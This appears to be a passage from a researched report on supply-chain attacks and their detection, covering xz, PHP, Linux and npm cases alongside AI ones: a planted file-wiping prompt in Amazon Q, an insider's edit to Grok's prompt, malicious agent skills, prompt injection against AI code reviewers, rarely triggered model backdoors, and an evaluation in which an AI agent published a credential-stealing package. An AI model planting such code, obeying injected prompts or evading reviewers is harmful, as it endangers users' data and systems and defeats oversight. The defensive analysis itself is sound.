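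xAI did not name the person or explain how they avoided review. The promise about employees suggests an insider. Grok itself told one user that a rogue employee had done it, but a chatbot's account of its own company is poor evidence. There had been an earlier case, however. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that change on an employee who had pushed it through without approval.

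Two months after the May incident, an outsider added a malicious prompt to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. On 23 July 2025, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that Amazon had released a version of the extension containing the prompt, which was meant to make the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources. The hacker claimed to have simply submitted a pull request and then planted the code.

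That claim suggests that a maintainer read the destructive prompt and merged it, but *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (Amazon Web Services [AWS], 2025) reports that the attacker committed the code directly, using an access token with excessive permissions. An automated process then included the code in a release. A second bulletin, AWS (2025), explains that the attacker had taken the token from the system that automatically builds the software. A pull request can trigger such a build, so the attacker may well have submitted one, but its purpose would have been to steal the token rather than to get the code approved.

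Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the dates from public records. The attacker planted the code on 13 July, and Amazon released it four days later as version 1.84.0. A change removed the code from the project about 27 hours after the release, and a clean version followed early on 19 July. Zenity Labs quotes the hacker telling 404 Media about a late-June pull request "from a random account with no existing access". It found no activity in the project that month by the account that later planted the prompt, though the hacker may have used another account.

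Amazon had removed the code four days before the press report, but AWS did not publish its bulletin until the evening after the story appeared. According to SC Media, AWS said it had been responding to a report from security researchers. The code did no damage because a syntax error prevented it from running. The hacker said the error was deliberate and the whole thing was a warning to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. No public evidence establishes whether the error was deliberate.

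### Skills and tools that anyone can publish

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became extremely popular in early 2026. Its users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) audited every skill on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it called ClawHavoc.

A typical malicious skill came with professional-looking documentation for a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or video summarizer. The documentation listed a helper program that the user supposedly had to install first, which was malware that stole passwords and wallets. Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, fell for much the same trick during his fake video meeting. The malware was stored elsewhere, so the skill might contain little more than misleading prose. Antiy CERT found that the documents often ran to 500 to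 700 lines and thought AI had probably written them. A few skills contained malicious code, including two that hid it among hundreds of lines of working code.

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub differ widely:

| Malicious skills | Counted by | As of | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | About 1 February 2026 | The 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| 1,184 | Antiy CERT | 5 February 2026 | All packages ever listed, including removed ones |
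| 824 | Koi | 16 February 2026 | Koi's running total, as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills |

Koi's two figures differ because it scanned again after the marketplace had grown much larger. Antiy's figure is higher than Koi's later one, probably largely because Antiy searched ClawHub's history and included skills that the marketplace's operators had already removed. That may not explain the whole gap, because Antiy dates 386 malicious skills to 31 January alone, more than Koi reported in the entire marketplace a day later. Koi may have missed some, or the two companies may have used different criteria.

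These figures do not measure the number of attackers. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, and two of those accounts uploaded 90% of them. Koi's finding of 824 out of 10,700 does not establish that about 8% of the skills available in mid-February were malicious, because its total may include skills that ClawHub had already removed. The number of victims is even harder to estimate. On 5 February, 60 malicious skills from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them, but a download does not show that anyone followed the instructions.

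The postmark-mcp case of September 2025 looks more like a long con. Postmark, which sends email for businesses, had written an MCP server that lets AI assistants use its service. An independent developer copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, which discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email.

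An assistant using the tool would have noticed nothing, because each email still went out as requested. Koi's automated scanner flagged the change in behavior. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates the company's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious version came out. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed remained. The attack was on an agent's tools more than on its instructions, because the harmful change was in the server's code and not in the tool descriptions that a model reads.

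The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded postmark-mcp on 15 September, two days before the malicious version, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi makes the package seem long established by citing 1,500 downloads "every single week" and warning that such a package can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The two download figures are compatible if the package existed for only a week or two. Koi's estimate that about 300 organizations were affected is a guess, since it assumes that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use.

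### Patience and earned trust

Few of these attackers spent long preparing. According to Pillar Security, the hackerbot-claw account was created on 20 February, one day before its campaign began. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish a skill. The first malicious skill in Antiy's timeline appeared on 27 January, and the mass uploads started four days later. A cluster of accounts published the TrapDoor packages in closely spaced waves. If the Amazon Q hacker's story is true, about two weeks passed between the pull request and the planted code, but the hacker did no useful work for Amazon in that time and relied on a stolen token.

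The Grok case is different because the person responsible probably already held a position of trust. An employee may have worked honestly at xAI for some time before changing the prompt. The case would count as a long con only if that person had taken the job, or earned the access, intending to make the change, and no public evidence suggests this.

Postmark-mcp comes closest to a long con, but it fits the definition poorly. The package had a run of clean releases, and its developer seemed trustworthy, with a real name, a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects and 31 other packages on npm. But the developer owned the package from the start, so no maintainer ever granted any authority over it. The useful work was mostly Postmark's, and much of the trust came from Postmark's name, because users could easily mistake the package for an official one. The clean releases also spanned only two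 days, which is very little time to earn a reputation.

The developer's intent is also uncertain. Koi wondered whether financial trouble or an offer of money had changed the developer's mind, which would make this a case of a sincere maintainer who later turned malicious. The short interval suggests that the theft was planned, but the stolen emails went to an address at what seemed to be another of the developer's side projects, and a careful planner would probably have hidden that connection better.

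The attackers had little need for a long con, which is a way to gain authority that somebody else controls. Anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub or an MCP server on npm under their own account. An attacker who does this has to attract users rather than win over a maintainer, and a familiar name or a convincing document may be enough to attract them.

Patience would help an attacker more against the instruction file of a popular project or the prompt of a widely used product, where somebody has to accept the change. The refusals at ambient-code and Datadog are weak evidence of how an agent would respond there, because those instructions came from a stranger and plainly had nothing to do with the agent's task. If a trusted maintainer had added a harmful line, the agent would have found it in the proper file, with a legitimate author and an ordinary history, and would have had much less reason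 to refuse.

People might also take longer to notice such a line. Grok's users noticed the problem because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If the altered prompt had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, many users might have attributed those answers to the model's training or its maker's politics.

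## What has caught these attacks

Half of these 14 cases were discovered before a harmful release reached users, and the other half afterward. Detection time is measured from the first malicious change to the first alarm.

| Case | Time to alarm | First sign of trouble | Who noticed | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | About a day | A copy of the source no longer matched the original | An automated nightly check | Before |
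| event-stream, 2018 | 24 days, then three weeks more to suspect an attack | An unexpected warning | Users | After |
| F-Droid, 2020 | Months | A security flaw in proposed code | A maintainer | Before |
| University of Minnesota patches, 2020 | Unknown | Faults in proposed code, not always the planted ones | Reviewers | Before |
| PHP, 2021 | Under 12 hours | A strange line in an accepted change | Contributors | Before |
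| OpenJS, 2024 | No malicious change known | Vague emails asking for authority | The foundation's team | Before |
| xz, 2024 | Nearly five weeks | Slow logins and memory errors | A user | After |
| Grok, 2025 | Hours | Replies about an unrelated subject | Users | After |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Up to eight days | New behavior in an update | A security company's scanner | After |
| Datadog, 2026 | 33 seconds | Malicious code in a pull request | An AI reviewer | Before |
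| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Under two and a half hours | A crashing computer | A user | After |
| Axios, 2026 | About 40 minutes | The malicious version, then deleted reports about it | Users and a project member | After |
| AISI test, July 2026 | Under 35 hours | Malicious text on the project's pages | An outside student | Before |
| OVHcloud, 2026 | Up to 94 minutes | A changed file fingerprint | A customer's automated check | After |

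Some of these may not have been attacks. The Minnesota patches were an experiment, the F-Droid flaw may have been an honest mistake, and nobody knows what the people who wrote to OpenJS intended.

All seven attacks caught early came from strangers who needed someone's approval or intruders who had broken in, and none came from people with legitimate authority over a project. By contrast, the new maintainers of event-stream and xz, the developer of postmark-mcp and apparently an xAI employee all got their changes to users. The sample is small, but it suggests that review mainly stops people who still need permission to make changes.

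### People who read the change

In late March 2021, somebody added a backdoor to the source code of PHP, a programming language common in web development. The attacker used the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, the language's creator, and described the change as a typo fix. PHP's developers routinely read changes after they go in, and three contributors noticed this one. WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports that one of them asked what the new line did, and another explained that it would run code sent by a visitor to a website. Nikita Popov, a PHP developer, reversed the change. According to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021), the backdoor was removed within 12 hours, on a Sunday, and no release contained it.

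Popov assumed that someone had taken over Lerdorf's account, so he removed its access. About 12 hours after the first change, a second one arrived under Popov's own name. In PHP's post-mortem, he concedes that blocking Lerdorf made little sense, because any account with access could submit a change under a false name. The usual access log showed neither change, so the team suspected a break-in at the server. Popov later learned that the server also accepted changes by a route that needed only a password. The attacker guessed a few usernames and got in once one was right. A leak of the user database would explain how the attacker knew the password, but someone with the database shouldn't have needed to guess usernames.

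The contributors understood the code within hours, but Popov took nine days to publish an explanation of how it got in, and was still unsure of part of it. Encouragingly, the contributors questioned a change made under the name of the language's creator. But this change was easy to question, because a contributor could explain the danger from a single line.

Reviewers did worse with Jia Tan. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a change that Tan's GitHub account made in November 2021 to libarchive, a project separate from xz. The change replaced a safer function for printing text with a less secure one. The project approved and merged it without anyone remarking on the less secure function. It remains uncertain whether the change was related to the xz attack.

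In July 2023 Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service, to stop testing the feature of xz that the backdoor would later use. A program labeled the request ready to merge because Tan was a listed contact for xz and had a history of contributions to it. The request was quickly approved. A Google security engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests. The approval therefore followed normal practice, and Tan's authority at xz was enough to get it.

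### An experiment on Linux reviewers

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux developers would accept what they called "hypocrite commits", patches that look useful but introduce a flaw. They sent five patches under two invented identities between 4 and 21 August 2020, according to the advisory board's timeline, as quoted by the kernel developer Pavel Machek.

Only three of the five University of Minnesota patches worked as a test. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a breakdown by LWN, a Linux news site. One patch was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. In another, the researchers botched the bug they meant to insert, so the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers rejected them all, though not always because of the bug.

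The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated after the affair became public in April 2021. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the board found none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel. The researchers' department confirmed the findings in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), with an exception about an email address that a visiting student had used.

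Refusing all three patches is a good result, but the sample is tiny. Reviewers who normally accepted half of such patches would still refuse all three one time in eight. A refusal for a reason unrelated to the bug is also weak evidence that the reviewer would have stopped a tidier patch with the same bug.

The cleanup may reveal more about review than the experiment did. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, posted a series of changes that would have removed 190 of the university's patches. More than 80 developers helped check them. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that he eventually removed 37. A kernel developer commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) explained that patches were removed only if the second review found them deficient. Reviewers had accepted these patches the first time, so unintended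 faults had got through review, although the three planted bugs had not.

Experienced kernel maintainers also raised a false alarm, apparently mistaking clumsy but sincere work for an attack. As late as 29 April 2021, Kroah-Hartman described commits from the university as bad-faith tests of the reviewers. A week later, Machek pointed out that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the kernel community owed the researchers an apology.

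The ethical objection was that the maintainers had never agreed to take part. One had spent time mentoring a contributor who did not exist. University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* argues that the researchers collected no personal data and studied a process, not individuals. They had also warned the community by email that malicious contributors could introduce bugs, but this general warning did not ask for consent. "Academic research should NOT waste the time of a community," one critic wrote in a message quoted by LWN.

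LWN's readers disagreed about how serious this was. A researcher who had complained to the conference that was due to publish the paper argued that wasted time is a harm, and that deliberate deception made it worse. Another reader thought comparisons with medical experiments were overblown, since employers routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails. A third replied that someone senior approves those tests. The University of Minnesota researchers withdrew the paper. In their apology, which appears in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, they conceded that they should not have used reviewers' time without the community's knowledge or permission.

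The critics had the better case, because the maintainers were unpaid by the university and bore the cost.

A larger test of the same kind would need approval from a project's leaders, who would then have to keep the test secret from their own reviewers.

### Refusals and side effects

The OpenJS team stopped whatever its correspondents were planning by not giving them any authority. Refusing access can stop an attack earlier than any other defense, but it also leaves the least evidence, because someone who never gets access never has to reveal what they wanted it for. The maintainers of event-stream and xz faced the same decision and granted access.

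The attacks on event-stream, xz and, in March, LiteLLM were each discovered by someone who noticed a side effect while using the software, not inspecting it. Side effects can expose even a trusted maintainer, which may be why they exposed both of the attackers who had gained authority over someone else's project. However, they appear only after the software is running on somebody's machine.

### Two copies that should match

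In 2003 Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel's source in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked it, so its maker, BitMover, also published a copy through an older system, CVS. On 5 November McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, told the kernel mailing list that somebody had changed the CVS copy directly. The change was under the name of a real developer, who denied making it, and it lacked the usual pointer to a record in the master copy.

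Larry McVoy, who ran BitMover, explained the check later that day. Every night a program converted the master copy, sent the result to the public server, and compared fingerprints of the files at both ends. If they differed, it emailed the staff. McVoy said the time from problem to repair was less than 24 hours.

At first McVoy thought the matter was "not a big deal". Then another developer asked to see the altered lines. According to an account on Politech, a mailing list on technology and politics, at least two very experienced programmers saw only slightly odd code. About two hours after McVoy's notice, a reader suggested that the code was a backdoor, and McVoy agreed and admitted that he had missed it. The lines looked like a routine error check, but one missing character meant that they would give a program complete control of the machine. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt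 of 2003* concludes that the attacker's identity will probably never be known.

How close the attack came to succeeding is debatable. McVoy thought a developer who used the CVS copy might have sent in a patch that included the backdoor. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, answered that the backdoor could not have reached a release, because he would at least read any emailed change to a core file, and the people who merged through BitKeeper did not use CVS. Torvalds was probably too confident that reading the change would expose the backdoor, since McVoy and others had looked at the lines without seeing the danger.

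Both the nightly comparison and the OVHcloud customer's check 23 years later worked without anyone understanding the code. Such checks need two copies that should be identical, but xz's release archives normally differed from its public source. Freund found a line in the archives that was missing from the source, but only after slow logins led him to look. These checks also can't detect a harmful change that a maintainer puts into both copies.

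### Scanners and AI reviewers

Automated scanning caught postmark-mcp after its release, and it caught the pull requests to Datadog before anyone merged them. Datadog's AI reviewer handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to Hamsen and colleagues. In the February attack, the first malicious command ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened, about 16 seconds before the alarm. Even a review that takes seconds can be too slow when opening a pull request is enough to start a program.

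Datadog has not published how many attacks its reviewer misses or how often it raises a false alarm. The closest published figures are for the AI auditor that Wang, Zhang and Shao tested on self-improving agents, which had a detection rate of 74.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.3%. At those rates, if one of a week's 10,000 pull requests were malicious, the auditor would have a three-in-four chance of flagging it and would also raise about 630 false alarms. Ordinary pull requests should cause far fewer false alarms, but even a rate of 0.1% would mean ten a week. A company with a security team could manage that, but it would be a burden for a lone volunteer.

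AI tools make mistakes in real investigations too, as Claude Code did at first during the LiteLLM attack. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means writing text to manipulate the AI reviewer. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that this succeeds against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, 58.4% of the time if the attacker gets ten attempts, though newer models resist it better.

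Scanners can also be compromised. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes a separate Anthropic evaluation in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's automated scanner, and stole credentials from the scanner.

Another approach is to look for suspicious people instead of suspicious code. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, searched xz's commits, discussions and mailing list for signs that a detection system might use. From January 2022 to June 2024, Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file edit, compared with 47 for Lasse Collin. Tan's influence over the project rose, some commits came at unusual hours, and the writing in Tan's messages fell into two clusters, which might mean that two people wrote them.

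These signs are much easier to recognize in hindsight. The number of lines per edit varied so widely that a few large changes could account for the difference. Tan had also sometimes submitted harmless code at odd hours. A sincere new co-maintainer would gain influence too, and Nealon found one at another project who had gained it faster than Tan. Welsh and colleagues propose a direction for research and have not tested a detector, so they offer no false-alarm rate.

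### Many eyes or luck

Supporters of open source have long argued that "many eyes" make software safer, because anyone can read the code and somebody will spot the flaw. After the 2003 attempt, the LWN reader dlang (2003) argued in *One attempt thwarted* that BitMover's engineers were among those eyes and happened to be first, and that it is normal for one person to find a problem and tell everyone else.

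Most of the xz backdoor was in the public repository for nearly five weeks, and nobody found it by reading the code. This is evidence against the "many eyes" claim, if the claim is about people reading code. Freund found the backdoor because his logins were slow, and he could easily have given up. The hidden code did not run under some of the conditions an investigator would create, so the slowdown disappeared when he first started the login program by hand.

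A weaker version of the claim holds. A discovery can be a fluke for the person who makes it and still be likely in a large community. If, to use invented numbers, each user has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing a symptom and tracing it to its cause, the chance that at least one user does so is about 10% among 1,000 users and about 95% among 30,000. Xz was about to gain many more users, and Freund was not the only person who had seen something odd.

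But the attacker was also removing symptoms. Version 5.6.1 was meant to stop the memory errors, and if logins had been faster too, even a larger number of users would have had little to notice. The backdoor might well have been found eventually, but perhaps too late if it had already reached stable Linux systems, so the luck was mostly in the timing. Public source code then helped Freund prove what he had found, which is an advantage of openness separate from having many readers.

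### Attacks nobody found

Nobody can calculate what share of these attacks has been caught, because nobody knows how many took place. Ten discovered attacks could be 10 out of 11 or 10 out of 1,000, and the public record would look the same.

The record also leaves out many refusals, because maintainers turn down bad patches all the time and few of them write about it. One LWN reader remarked that the Minnesota affair made news because a university was banned, whereas nobody reports the banning of an unknown individual. Counting undetected attacks would lower the share of attacks that are caught, and counting unreported refusals would raise it, so we cannot tell whether the known cases overstate or understate that share.

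The known attacks probably exaggerate how useful side effects are for detection, because an attack without any is less likely to be discovered. Planted bugs avoid this problem, since the experimenter knows how many there were. This gave the Minnesota researchers' attempt scientific value, but three usable patches from strangers are too few to estimate how often reviewers catch bugs planted by strangers, let alone by trusted maintainers.

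AISI was similarly cautious about its own incident. It wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

### Alarms for changed behavior

Some of the warning signs in the known cases have counterparts in AI pipelines that could reveal altered data, scores or instructions even when the alterations cause no crash or slowdown.

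Users may notice strange answers, as Grok's users did, but if a model slightly favors one company's products, its users have nothing to compare its answers with.

A developer can check a change by putting the same questions to the model before and after it. But a model's scores vary from run to run. On a 500-question test where a model usually gets 70% right, two runs without any tampering can differ by a couple of percentage points by chance, so a small deliberate shift would be hard to see. Altered scoring rules are easier to detect. If the developer has kept the model's old answers, they can grade them with both the old and new scorers, and any difference must come from the scorer. Someone would still have to decide whether the difference was a correction or sabotage.

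An agent that acts on the world may leave traces outside its own text. AISI noticed its agents because of unusual network traffic, and a backdoored agent that sends private data to an outside server would also produce traffic. A biased summary or a subtly flawed program would not produce such traffic, but detectors that monitor a model's internal activity might catch some of these cases.

Backdoors with a rare trigger are the hardest to notice. If the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it. A service that handles ten million requests a day would receive it about ten times daily, but each user would see only one odd answer from a system that often gives odd answers, and would have little reason to report it.

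## Controls that do not rely on one attentive reader

One engineer discovered the xz backdoor because he kept investigating why his logins were slow. Several controls rely less on someone being this attentive. Lins and colleagues assessed many of them in April 2024, about two weeks after the disclosure. They call their analysis preliminary and expect that other routes of attack would remain even if projects adopted all their suggestions.

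### Approval by two people

GitHub and similar sites can block a merge until a set number of other people have approved the change. This stops a lone maintainer, or a thief using that maintainer's account, from quietly changing the source. It would have obstructed right9ctrl, who acted alone in adding the harmful dependency to event-stream, and stopped Jia Tan from merging 24 xz pull requests without anyone else's review.

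Requiring a second person's approval might not have stopped the xz backdoor, because other people approved some of Tan's important requests. Lasse Collin confirmed to Google's testing service that Tan was a co-maintainer, and the people running the service later approved Tan's request to stop testing the feature that the backdoor would use. Collin also seems to have committed the disguised typo that disabled a security feature. If he had been required to approve the test files too, he would have seen only meaningless bytes.

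A two-approval rule is weaker if the attacker is one of the approvers. Suppose each honest reviewer independently has an even chance of spotting a harmful change. Two honest reviewers would both miss it one time in four. If the attacker holds one of the approving accounts, the chance of a miss rises to one in two, and an attacker who holds both can always get the change approved. A long con is a way to get such an account, and someone who runs sockpuppets may try to get two.

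Requiring approval for source changes also does not control who can publish. In the Axios attack of March 2026, the attacker published directly to npm from the lead maintainer's stolen account. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, reports that another maintainer responded first but had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so they could not lock the attacker out or prevent repairs from being undone, and had to ask npm for help. Giving both maintainers equal permissions would have helped in this attack, but in a long con it would let the con artist lock out the honest maintainer.

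The anonymity network Tor avoids relying on one person by requiring a majority of certain servers to agree on which computers belong to the network. A small, hand-picked group of people whom the Tor community knows personally runs these servers. Most open-source projects don't have enough maintainers to require a majority.

Lins and colleagues suggest paying maintainers so they have more time for review and less need to hand sensitive tasks to people they barely know. A financially secure maintainer is also more expensive to bribe. Users can arrange a second review themselves with tools such as Cargo Vet, which checks whether someone the user trusts has audited each outside package. This helps when a project has only one maintainer, but someone still has to do the audits.

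### Comparing a release with its source

If a build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it, and a mismatch with the published file can reveal that someone tampered with the build machine or replaced the finished file.

A reproducible build alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Distributions built from the release archive, which contained the trigger, so anyone who repeated the build from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have shown the altered build file, but among many legitimate differences.

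Lins and colleagues recommend eliminating differences between a project's release archives and its repository. An automated process could create each archive from instructions that anyone can read in the repository, or distributions could build directly from the repository. When they checked about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the tagged source. They could not trace the exact origin of the code in nine others. The rest used separately prepared archives or another distribution channel. Some mature projects have no public repository to compare their releases with.

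If distributions had built xz from its repository, Tan would have had to put the trigger there too. That would have made discovery more likely but not certain, since most of the backdoor was already in the repository and nobody recognized it. Lins and colleagues also suggest storing the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves. Tan's files would then have been harder to justify, although some of xz's genuine test files were handmade and had no such commands.

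Comparing published packages with the public repository works better against stolen accounts. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 had no matching release in the repository, so an automatic check could have rejected them at once. The same check might have failed in October, when the attacker controlled the company's repositories and could have changed the source too.

A related check is a transparency log, a public record of every release. Maintainers can watch it for releases they did not make. This would help an attentive maintainer whose account had been stolen, but it would not have helped with xz, because Tan was authorized to make the releases.

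### Signed provenance

A signed provenance record shows which source code and build process produced a file. On npm, a project can use trusted publishing to name an automated process that may publish its releases. The process proves its identity each time it publishes, so the project does not need to store a long-lived password.

Axios already used trusted publishing for its main series of releases. npm's public data linked the genuine version 1.14.0 to the project's automated process, but 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's account, whose email address had changed. Trend Micro notes that every legitimate release in that series had this link. A tool that rejected any version without it would have blocked 1.14.1. The attackers also published a malicious version in an older series, but genuine releases in that series still used a stored credential, so a missing link there would not have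 been suspicious.

Valid provenance does not show that a file is safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes an August 2026 package release with valid npm provenance that stole cloud credentials and spread itself through three registries. LiteLLM's release process also signed the malicious October 2026 version, and Tan's signatures on the xz archives were genuine. In each case the record of the file's origin could be correct because the malicious code had been added before the record was made or the authorized person was the attacker.

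The system that issues the records can have flaws too. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm identified a project's repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. According to the security company that found the flaw, this exposed more than 1,500 packages to attackers, who would not have needed stolen credentials. GitHub fixed it on 2 October, almost four months after the company reported it.

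### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a tool ignore new versions until they have been public for a set time. Woodruff (2025) argued for this in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* because people usually discover malicious releases quickly. The table shows how long each malicious release would have exposed a user who installed it as soon as the wait ended.

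| Malicious release | Time until removal or public warning | Exposure after a three-day wait | Exposure after a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 2.5 hours | None | None |
| Axios, 2026 | About 3 hours | None | None |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | 8 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | 31 days | 27 days |
| event-stream, 2018 | 52 days | 49 days | 45 days |

Even a one-day wait would have blocked the Axios releases, as Datadog Security Labs points out. For xz, 34 days passed between the release of version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and the public warning on 29 March. With a seven-day wait, an automatic updater would have installed the backdoor on 2 March. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that Snyk's update tool has a fixed wait of 21 days, which would have delayed the installation only until 16 March.

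Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that in eight of them the danger lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents, in which waiting before adopting new releases could have blocked most of the short-lived malicious ones. Both samples contain only discovered attacks, so they probably overstate how well waiting works against attacks in general. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a maintainer.

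Debian has long had its own waiting period, in which new packages normally spend two to ten days in its development branch before moving to its testing branch. The backdoored xz got through that wait, but it had not reached Debian's stable version, which has a separate and much longer release process, when the backdoor was disclosed.

A wait protects only the tools that apply it. The engineer who discovered the LiteLLM attack had a safe version in their own project, but an add-on in their code editor fetched the malicious one. The OVHcloud attacker replaced files in existing releases, so a tool that counted the wait from the release date would have treated those files as old. Waiting also delays useful fixes, which is why GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, exempts security updates.

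*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malicious version first and get hacked. That fairly describes the LiteLLM case, which came to light when the malware crashed a user's computer. But security companies can also inspect a release without becoming victims. A StepSecurity employee filed the two Axios reports that the attacker deleted, and Koi's scanner caught postmark-mcp. If everyone waited a week, scanners would have more time, but attacks that are noticed only when someone runs the software would be found a week later.

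The essay proposes that registries hold every new release in a queue for a few days before anyone can install it normally. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify all the project's maintainers. With that notice, the other Axios maintainers might have stopped a release they had not planned. A shared queue seems fairer than leaving each user to set a delay, and it would protect people who have never heard of setting one. It would help less against a long con, because the maintainer who receives the notice may be the attacker.

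### Checking the contributor

Debian vets candidates in person. Lins and colleagues suggest that other projects could require digital proof of identity before making someone a maintainer, perhaps through the European Union's online identity system. This would probably have made it harder for an invented Jia Tan to become a maintainer. But an attacker might steal an identity, deceive the authority that verifies identities, or bribe or threaten a real person into lending theirs. If a government was behind the xz attack, it could presumably have supplied convincing identity documents.

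Identity checks can also harm honest contributors. Some work under pseudonyms because they build privacy tools that their governments oppose, and Lins and colleagues warn that publishing maintainers' real names could expose them to repression or prosecution. A project could keep the names confidential, but a volunteer would then have to protect sensitive records.

Kalu and colleagues propose checking a contributor's record instead. Their reputation system, ARMS, would combine seven security signals, such as how quickly the contributor fixes vulnerabilities and whether their projects use security scanning. It would also consider the account's age and the contributor's connections to other developers. Maintainers would get a score and a recommendation, such as having two people review the contributor's changes.

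The proposal uses xz as an example. Jia Tan's account dated from January 2021 and had little public history when Tan approached the project that October, so Tan would have scored poorly. But Collin gave Tan commit access more than a year later, when Tan had a public record of useful work that would presumably have raised the score. Even at the start, a low score might not have kept Tan out, because Kalu and colleagues recommend extra checks, not rejection, for people with short histories.

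Kalu and colleagues concede that no reputation system works against an insider who builds trust deliberately, though they say such attacks take considerable resources. Their system might help a successful con artist, because it recommends faster handling of contributions from people with high scores. It seems more useful for identifying inexperienced contributors, which is also one of its aims.

They also expect some people to contribute less if they know a system is scoring them, and they warn that scores could be unfair or easy to manipulate. To limit the harm, they would make participation voluntary, show scores only to the maintainers concerned, and use the system only on important projects. They have designed studies of its accuracy and its effect on contributors, but the proposal contains no results.

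Welsh and colleagues would use changes in behavior to decide which files to test more closely. If someone's influence over a file rose while their relations with other developers changed, the file would get extra testing. A false alarm would take some testing time but would not necessarily damage anyone's reputation. The method would need a reliable picture of normal behavior, and a project run by one or two volunteers may have too little activity to provide one.

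### Certified components

A different proposal would have specialists check the software itself. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, describes a catalog of approved components for people and AI agents. Each component would go through automated checks of its provenance and build, a security review by people, and trial runs in an isolated environment. It would then receive a rating of how thoroughly reviewers had examined it.

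One argument for a catalog is that AI agents install far more software than anyone can approve item by item. Adebayo cites a security company's research, which found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. Restricting agents to a catalog would let one careful review serve many users.

Enyedi argues that certification would have prevented the xz attack by requiring review by several people and trial runs that would expose the hidden code. This is too optimistic. The backdoor sometimes stayed inactive under examination, so a trial run might well have shown nothing unusual, and reviewers would have faced the same unreadable test files. The proposal's main advantage is that reviewers would probably have had more time than Collin and less reason to trust Tan.

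The proposal also needs a large supply of qualified reviewers. Enyedi says it is still unclear how to certify thousands of components, or where automated checks could safely replace people. Microsoft has a curated collection of components for its Azure cloud service, but that collection is narrower and Microsoft's own engineers support it. Certification would give reviewers a great deal of authority, so a patient attacker might try to become one.

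### What projects have adopted

Waiting periods have moved furthest from advice into normal use. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the feature became generally available, 135 of them (about 9%) had set a waiting period. Most projects that set a general delay chose seven days. Security was the only stated reason in 75 cases, 43 of which were responses to a warning from an automated checking tool.

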